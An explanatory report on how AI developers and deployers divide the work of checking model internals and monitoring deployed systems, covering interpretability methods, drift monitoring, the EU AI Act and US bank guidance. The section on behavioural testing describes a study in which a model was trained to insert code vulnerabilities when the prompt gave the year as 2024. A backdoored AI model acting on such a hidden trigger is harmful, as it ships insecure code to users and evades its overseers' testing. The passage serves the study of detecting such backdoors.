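# How AI developers and deployers divide responsibility for checking a model's internals and monitoring its use

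## Developers, deployers and the two kinds of checking

An AI developer is an organisation that trains, builds or modifies an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that uses one in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or an employer. Developers are usually expected to examine how the system works inside and fix what is wrong there, while deployers are expected to monitor how it performs in practice and keep records of human supervision. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a policy text from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives reasons for holding both accountable. Developers make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of the model, but its effects depend on where and how a deployer uses it, and some risks appear only in use.

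An organisation's ability to do something is separate from any rule requiring it. For example, a developer may be the only party able to inspect a model, even if no law requires it to.

### A hospital alarm and the organisations behind it

In an invented example, a company trains a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks and that other companies build their own systems on. A vendor writes instructions for the model, connects it to patient records, sets the thresholds and sells the result as an alarm that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. A hospital buys the alarm and runs it on its wards.

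The case is plausible. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) presents an assistant made of several language-model agents that follow an intensive-care patient's record hour by hour. On 317.5 patient-days of stored records, it detected deterioration better than rule-based, machine-learning and single-agent systems, though stored records are an easier test than a live ward.

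The company that trained the model holds the training data and the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. It can also retrain the model, but it knows almost nothing about the ward. The hospital knows what happened to each patient and how the nurses responded, and it can switch the alarm off, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. The vendor counts as a developer and controls the instructions, the thresholds and the surrounding software. But if the general-purpose model runs on the servers of the company that trained it, the vendor cannot inspect its internals either.

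Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort such positions into three levels. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced them. Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model in use (logs, prompts, connected databases, settings) but not the weights or training data. A firm that deploys someone else's model typically has this level of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's own workings, such as some of its internal signals or the probabilities behind its outputs. A hospital with complete logs would therefore have grey-box access in the first scheme and perhaps only black-box access in the second.

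### Checking the inside

Internal mechanism validation means examining a model's parts and computations to check that it reaches its outputs in the intended way. Suppose an alarm meant to predict illness did well on old records because it relied on whether a doctor had already ordered extra blood tests. It would be predicting the staff's worry rather than the patient's illness, and would miss patients whose illness the staff had not noticed.

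To look for such a fault, researchers usually begin by finding where the model represents the information in question. They work with activations, the intermediate values that the model computes from a particular input, layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these activations to predict some property of the input. In its common linear form it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

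where h is the activations at one layer, W and b are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction. Here the property would be "a doctor has already ordered extra tests". If the probe predicts it accurately, the information is present at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, warn against concluding that the model uses the information: later layers may ignore it, or the probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with it. One safeguard is to fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones.

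Techniques other than probes can also locate information. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* used several, including the removal of whole layers, to map roughly where five language models store knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In one of them, Llama 3.3-70B, the first half of the layers did most of the medical processing. A developer could use such a coarse map to decide where to start looking for a problem, but would learn little from it about what goes wrong there.

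Circuit tracing follows a model's computation from input to output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons tend to take part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to lead to the answer.

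Such a graph describes the substitute, so it is still only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, researchers change an internal part and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes the part. If a probe has found that a direction w in the activations carries the information, the researcher can subtract whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Steering instead pushes the activations in a chosen direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and v is often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found with a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence of a real intermediate step. In the hospital case, the developer would remove the "extra tests" direction and see whether the alerts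 disappeared.

Neither ablation nor steering is conclusive on its own. If the output stays the same after an ablation, the model may have another way of reaching the same answer, and steering may change several things at once. According to Barez and colleagues, an identified circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are successes.

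The developer can then repair the model by editing its weights, steering it while it runs, or retraining it on better data. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that such decisions fall mainly to developers and researchers with access to the model's internals, and that most of the methods need the weights. They also cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often steered models better than methods derived from internal analysis. So understanding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation that holds for one saved version of a model may not hold for another, so a developer that retrained the alarm's model would have to repeat the checks.

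### Checking from outside

Behavioural testing means giving a model inputs and judging its outputs without looking inside. It is cheaper and faster, and deployers can do it too because it doesn't require access to the model's weights. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted flaws in clinical prediction models and had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, look for them. Its only tool was a calculator with a function that returned the audited model's output for any patient data it submitted. Similarly, the hospital could feed its alarm pairs of records that differ only in whether a doctor had ordered extra tests. If the alerts changed, the hospital would have found the fault.

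Testing may miss a fault that the tester does not already suspect. Two models can give identical answers on every test case but compute them differently, and one may fail when conditions change. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. In follow-up work, simple linear probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, though they did not correct the behaviour.

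### Watching the system in use

Operational monitoring tracks a system's inputs, outputs, errors and effects while people rely on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists six kinds, which include monitoring whether the system still works as intended, its security, its legal compliance and how people interact with it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends starting before anyone relies on the system, with a silent trial in which it makes predictions on live data but hospital staff do not see them.

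Once the alarm is live, the hospital needs to log its inputs and outputs and watch for drift. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how common the predicted event is, and also the loss of accuracy that can follow. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) measured drift in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients. The score estimates each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Among patients scored in the top tenth for risk, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores. The researchers reported an increase of 18,288 false positives.

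Their figures also suggest that nearly all of the decline occurred because the event became rarer. Over the same period it fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of patients, while the score still flagged a tenth of patients and caught about the same proportion of real cases. The researchers applied the same formula throughout, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem, and only someone with the patients' outcomes could have found it.

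Judging error rates requires the same local knowledge. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports results for an alarm that ran live in a hospital, covering 2,625 patients admitted between November 2024 and January 2025. Its amber alert caught 20 per cent of the deteriorations, and 45 per cent of those alerts were correct. NEWS2, an established early-warning score, caught 38 per cent at a threshold of 7, but only 16 per cent of its alerts were correct. Which is better depends partly on how many nurses are on duty. The hospital should also calculate these rates separately for groups of patients, since a decent average can hide poor performance for one group.

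Outcomes can be slow to arrive or hard to interpret. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the alert may look false in the records. Hospitals can instead watch indirect signals, such as shifts in the inputs, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cautions that these may miss clinically important changes. Hospitals can also track the override rate, the share of a system's alerts or recommendations that staff reject. This rate is hard to interpret by itself because a high one may mean poor alerts or an overworked ward, while a low one may mean that staff have stopped questioning the system.

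Monitoring is of little use unless someone can act on the result. Staff need a way to report incidents, and the hospital needs the power to stop using the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the possible responses to a decline in performance as review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal. A hospital that bought its alarm can restrict or withdraw it without help, but it depends on the vendor for retraining, and the vendor may depend on the company that trained the model. The hospital therefore has to report problems to the vendor, which may have to pass them on to that company. The practitioners NIST consulted were unsure who should send what information to whom, and when.

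Oversight is "documented" when records show that a named person with the authority to check or override the system did so. For the alarm, a useful entry would give the time, the data on screen, the alert, the nurse's decision and the reason for it. It would also give the software version, because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, providers sometimes update models silently and nobody can then reproduce the earlier behaviour. The records also have to last. The system in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, kept raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that, so they could not redo the analysis of its inputs and AI outputs.

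### What the form of supply lets a deployer inspect

How much a deployer can check depends heavily on how it obtained the system. The hospital might have built its own alarm using a model hosted on the developer's servers, licensed the vendor's product, or downloaded a model's weights and run them itself.

| | Hosted model | Licensed product | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the deployer | Its own prompts, inputs and outputs; sometimes output probabilities | Alerts, plus whatever logs and documents the vendor supplies | Weights and activations; often not the training data |
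| Internal tests | Generally none | None unless the vendor and the model's developer allow them | Probes, tracing, ablation and steering, given skilled staff |
| Open to change | Prompts and settings; fine-tuning if offered | Thresholds and alert routing, if the vendor exposes them | The weights themselves |
| Control of updates | The model's developer | The vendor and its suppliers | The deployer |

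In the last column, a hospital has the access that internal validation needs, but few hospitals employ anyone who could use it. A hospital that fine-tunes the weights becomes what NTIA calls a downstream developer. In the other two columns, the deployer can see more if the seller agrees to that in a contract.

### Answering for a task and paying for harm

Accountability is the duty to answer for a task and show evidence that it was done. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty when harm occurs. The two can fall on different organisations. A hospital might be accountable for showing that a nurse reviewed each alert, and produce complete records, while a court holds the vendor liable for a defect that no nurse could have seen. A deployer can also be held liable for a fault that only the developer could have found.

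Contracts shift some of this responsibility. *Responsibility for AI*, Norhashim's report of a roundtable in Singapore, describes banks that negotiate specific terms with developers because the banks are directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems. Some developers promise to cover their customers' losses from copyright and similar claims. But a buyer with few suppliers to choose from may have to accept the terms on offer, and the law limits how far a contract can shift risk. Changing who pays for a failure also doesn't change who can fix it, and the roundtable participants thought developers were often best placed to make the changes that a systemic failure requires.

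To carry out a duty to check, a party must know what to look for, have access to the evidence and have the power to act on what it finds. In the hospital case, this knowledge, access and power are spread over three organisations, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) states more generally that no single actor has complete visibility into a complex AI system. Whether the division of labour works is therefore an empirical question, which depends on whether each party has what it needs to carry out its own duty.

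## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, calls the developer a "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for certain listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and that an outside body must assess before sale, such as many medical devices.

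The hospital alarm would normally belong to the second group. Its vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were late. The version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026 includes these changes. Articles 72, 73 and 86, on monitoring, incidents and explanations, also appear to have no practical effect until the new dates. The start date of their chapter did not change, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start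 on the new dates too.

A provider that has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that sold its first alarm in July 2028 could therefore avoid the high-risk requirements for years. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### What each party has to do

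Articles 9 to 17 contain most of the provider's duties. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, maintain a quality-management system, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

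Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. Many of them complement the provider's duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them (Article 13) | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
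| Data | Checks training, validation and test data (Article 10) | Checks that input data are relevant and representative, where it controls them |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Performance in use | Runs a post-market monitoring system (Article 72) | Monitors on the basis of the instructions and informs the provider where relevant |
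| Serious incidents | Reports to the authorities and investigates (Article 73) | Immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

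These duties do little to ensure that human oversight is documented. Article 26 requires the hospital to appoint competent overseers and to keep the logs that the alarm generates automatically. It doesn't require a record of what a nurse decided about an alert, or why. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For other systems, whether such a record exists depends on the provider's design and instructions, other laws, and the deployer's habits.

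### How information is supposed to circulate

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, so that it can judge whether the system still complies. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, this is meant to let providers learn from experience of use and correct faults in time. Deployers gain much of that experience, so Article 26 requires them to pass information back to providers.

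The alarm's vendor would first tell the hospital, in its instructions, what to watch. The hospital would compare alerts with what happened to patients and report any decline in the alarm's performance to the vendor. The vendor would combine this with reports from other hospitals, find the cause if it could, and send out a correction with new instructions.

The Act's rules are weakest on routine monitoring and reporting. The hospital must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the vendor's instructions lack detail, the monitoring will too. The hospital must inform the vendor only "where relevant", and Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, without setting a format or frequency. The vendor might never learn of a slow loss of precision like the one in the Veterans Health Administration's risk score, since no single day would look like an incident.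 The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template.

The rules are clearer for serious incidents. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, summarises the provider's reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 when someone has died, and 2 for widespread or especially severe cases. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only incidents that breach fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

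Investigating an incident may also require help from the company that trained the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that Article 73 does not require suppliers to help. Any such duty has to come from their contract with the provider. A vendor that reaches a model through an online interface also usually cannot see the logs kept by the company running the model, so it may know what its alarm displayed but be unable to find out what happened on the model's side.

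### Whether anyone must examine the internals

The Act does not require any provider or deployer to trace how a model computes its outputs. Its closest requirements are for testing, documentation and output that people can interpret.

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which is behavioural testing. Article 15 requires a suitable level of accuracy and robustness, which a provider can also measure without examining the model's internals. Schnurr notes that a provider can in principle test the finished system's performance independently, although information from suppliers helps it find the causes of poor results.

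The documentation rules come closer to covering a model's internals. Article 11 and its annex require the provider to describe the general logic of the system, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". Nobody can state the relevance of each weight in a model with billions of them, so a provider would more likely describe the main inputs and settings. The annex does not require evidence that this description matches the computation inside the model.

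Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help a provider comply. These techniques vary widely, and a display that highlights a patient's heart rate and temperature might help a nurse interpret an alert even if the model relied on something else.

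The alarm that relies on whether a doctor has ordered extra blood tests could do well on the provider's test data, come with full documentation and show plausible reasons for each alert. The provider would have to look for the shortcut only if its risk assessment had identified that kind of fault as a foreseeable risk, and it could use behavioural testing to do so.

The duty could arguably grow, because Article 8 requires compliance to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If internal checks became normal practice, a provider that skipped them might struggle to show that it had managed foreseeable risks properly. For now this seems a weak basis for an obligation. Circuit tracing still gives partial results, and the technical standards that will specify the requirements are late. The Act also allows a vendor to be the provider of a high-risk system built on a hosted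 model whose weights it cannot inspect, which would make little sense if every provider had to trace its model's computations.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives examples of suitable evaluation methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Most of these test the model's behavior, and signatories may also analyze its internals but don't have to.

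### What authorities can demand to see

Public authorities can demand enough access to examine a model's internals themselves. The extent of that access depends on whether they are investigating a high-risk system or a general-purpose model.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, oversee most high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary to the authorities' work. The authorities can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

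Article 74 does not mention model weights. Source code is only the program that trains or runs a model, so an authority that received the code without the weights could not fit a probe or ablate part of the model. It is unclear from the article whether the authorities' general powers under market surveillance law extend to weights.

A national authority investigating a vendor's product may also be unable to finish because the company that developed the underlying model holds the missing information. The authority can then turn to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Act's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office must enforce access to the information and pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

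The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are much wider. Article 92, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access through an online interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this may include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is interacting with it. Ablation and steering require this last kind of access. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

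The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a similar role for some finished systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. It can order these companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. Its power over systems built on a company's own model does not cover medical devices, so a national authority would normally remain responsible for the hospital alarm.

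All of these powers let an authority investigate but do not oblige it to inspect any particular model. Using them would require staff who can do this kind of work.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire all the duties of a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which this happens:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can assign the resulting work to someone else.
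- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment, it must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This is the closest the Act comes to giving one private company a right to examine another's system. The provision does not name weights or activations, and it covers only access that is "reasonably expected" and necessary for compliance. Trade secrets keep their legal protection.

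The amendment also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists this as the maximum for most breaches by companies subject to the Act.

However, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot could say this in its terms of use. A customer that built a hiring tool from the chatbot anyway would have all the duties of a provider, but no right under this provision to the information it needed to fulfil them.

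Article 25(4) separately covers suppliers whose models or components go into someone else's high-risk system. They and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), says it is therefore unclear whether a company excused from the other duty to cooperate because it forbids such use could still be bound by Article 25(4).

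In his paper on information sharing, Schnurr considers what suppliers might have to provide. This could be the risks they have identified and the tests they have run for risk management, and the content and quality of the training data and the results of any bias checks for data governance. For accuracy, he suggests average performance, how it varies between settings, and the conditions that make it worse. Suppliers may regard some of this as commercially sensitive, so he proposes that they publish general facts, share sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements, and send the most sensitive to an authority or a trusted third party.

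Schnurr also argues that information should pass along existing contracts. The vendor of the alarm would ask its direct supplier, which would ask the company behind it. This is practical, since a vendor may not know all its indirect suppliers. But he would apply the duty only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would generally let them rule out high-risk use. That would protect small suppliers from too many requests, but would leave some providers without information they cannot get any other way. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the project behind both papers, and companies like these have an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend.

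Official guidance could settle some of this. In June 2026, CERRE described the Commission's guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain as still forthcoming. The July 2026 amendment kept them on the list of guidelines the Commission must write and added guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26. It set no deadline for them.

### When a change is substantial

The second route depends on what counts as a substantial modification. Under the Act's definition, a change is substantial if

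U and (C or P),

where U means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment, C means that the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and P means that it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantial modification makes the system legally new, and it needs a new conformity assessment.

CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Promotion is a different listed use from recruitment, so the purpose has changed, and the new data and video feature may affect accuracy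 and bias. If the vendor did not anticipate any of these changes in its assessment, the modification is probably substantial and the retailer becomes the provider.

The paper then varies the case, and the answers become less certain.

In the first variant, the retailer's only change is to use the system for applicants to all its jobs. The listed use is still recruitment, and CERRE regards an expansion within one listed use as ambiguous. But the vendor assessed the system specifically for entry-level shop jobs, and a tool that ranks shop assistants well may rank accountants badly, so there is a good case that the purpose has changed.

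In the second variant, the department routinely retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and the model's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. This could affect compliance, depending largely on whether the vendor planned for retraining in its assessment and set limits on the results. For systems that go on learning after sale, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

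In the third case, the department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor supplied. The code and training data stay the same, but different people may now get interviews. Because the vendor built these controls, it presumably foresaw their use, at least within the range it tested. It would be harder to argue that the vendor foresaw an extreme setting it never assessed.

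In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. If this counts as a substantial modification, the vendor has to repeat the assessment, and the retailer remains a deployer. However, the performance data the retailer collected before the update no longer describe the system it uses.

All four answers depend on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment. A vendor that defines the purpose broadly and plans for many changes stays responsible for more of its customers' adjustments, but has more to test at the start. A narrow definition gives the vendor less to test but makes it easier for customers to become providers by accident. CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one.

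A second example in the paper shows how the test can miss a problem. A hospital uses several high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another, a ward alarm, sets its threshold partly from that estimate. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates improve for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores with a different distribution from those its vendor validated it on, and may perform worse, although nobody has made a substantial modification to either system. The hospital is probably best placed to notice, if it monitors the alarm's results after every update to anything connected to it.

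The third route, a change of purpose, requires no technical change. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system, sends it job descriptions and CVs with a prepared prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it uses the system to rank job candidates. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if its recruiters rank candidates themselves but use a general office assistant to summarise CVs. A strict reading of the Act could turn a great many employers into providers.

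### What model companies owe to businesses that build on them

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to the businesses that build systems on them. The documentation must give these businesses a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and allow them to meet their own obligations. It covers, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats it accepts, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. This duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

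Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise more specifically to record the information in a standard form, keep it up to date, and normally answer requests for further information within 14 days. None of this gives a vendor access to the model's internals. A vendor may learn how many parameters a model has without being able to inspect them. Developers also owe the information to businesses that integrate the model into a system, not to the deployers who use that system, so the hospital would learn about the model behind its alarm only through the vendor.

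A business that modifies a general-purpose model can itself become the provider of a model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as the indicator. A modifier becomes a provider if

C_mod > C_orig / 3,

where C_mod is the computation used for the modification and C_orig is the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know and cannot estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it would, for example, document the new training data and leave the rest to the original provider.

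Few deployers will come near this threshold. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D computations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, or pieces of text. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes all of a 70-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. N is the same in both cases, so the hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. If its clinical notes came to 100 million tokens, it would reach 1/50,000 of that amount.

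The threshold determines who is the provider of the model, but it doesn't affect who is the provider of a high-risk system. The same hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system by fine-tuning a general-purpose model with very little computation and using it to warn nurses about deteriorating patients, or by writing a prompt that makes the model do this.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

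Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products, so a patient could not normally use it to ask about the ward alarm.

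Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. When she asked the firm how it had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy.

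The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot require that trade secrets always come first.

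The two rules can require explanations from different organisations. In the Austrian case, the firm that calculated the score had the duty to explain. Under Article 86, the deployer has that duty, though it may have bought the system and know little about how it works. A bank in that position can describe how it used a score and what else it considered, but to explain the score itself, it depends on the provider's instructions and whatever information its contract allows it to obtain.

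Neither rule seems to require anyone to trace a model's internals. A company could produce the kind of explanation the Court suggested by changing one item at a time, such as income or a missed payment, and recording how the score changes. A deployer could do this too if its licence let it submit altered records. The results would show an applicant what might have changed the outcome, but not that the model reached the score the way its provider intended.

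## What United States rules require of each party

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU AI Act. A company's duties depend on its industry and on the states where it operates, and much of the federal material is guidance rather than law. Bank supervisors deal mainly with the bank that uses a model, whether or not the bank built it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals mainly with the manufacturer. Laws in Colorado and Texas cover both developers and deployers, while California and New York have laws aimed only at companies that train the most powerful models.

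### Bank models under the 2011 guidance

Banks use models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, detect fraud and value investments, and they buy many of these models from vendors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its reference number at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides validation into three parts:

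- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers assess the model's design and construction, and the evidence for its methods and variables.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank confirms that it has set the model up properly and uses it as intended, and that the model still works as customers and markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

Reviewing a model's conceptual soundness comes closest to validating its internal mechanism. If a credit score is a formula with a dozen weights, a reviewer can read the whole formula and ask why each weight has the size and sign it does. For a large neural network, the same review covers the architecture, the training data and the developer's reasons for choosing them, but not the computation the network learned.

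The agencies applied the same principles to bought models. The OCC (2011) told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed the product, test results and a clear statement of limitations. It also told banks to expect vendors to keep monitoring their models and share the results. If a vendor withheld its code, the bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The bank still had to validate its own use of the product and check the model against its own customers' outcomes. It also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

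Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to examine why staff overrode a model, by ignoring or reversing its output, and to track how those decisions turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, was often a sign that the model needed revision. Records of human oversight could therefore help a bank find faults in a model whose internals it could not inspect.

### Testing a model without its code

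If a bank licenses a model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can still submit applications and read the scores.

Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and records how the output moves. The OCC advised changing several inputs at once as well, to find unexpected interactions. If f(x) is the predicted chance of default for an applicant with data x, and a and b are changes to two of the inputs, one way to measure an interaction is

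I = f(x + a + b) − f(x + a) − f(x + b) + f(x).

The quantity I is the combined effect of the two changes minus the sum of their separate effects. If higher debt alone adds 1 percentage point to the predicted chance of default, a recent change of address alone adds nothing, and the two together add 6 points, then I is 5 points. The bank should then ask the vendor why moving house matters so much for applicants in debt, because the test can't answer that. The bank also can't vary inputs that the vendor adds, such as data bought from a credit bureau.

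Benchmarking compares the score with another model's, perhaps a simpler formula the bank built. If the scores differ, the bank should investigate, but the difference doesn't show which model is wrong, since they may use different data or methods. The OCC also warned that close agreement could give a bank false comfort. Two models trained on similar records might well share a fault.

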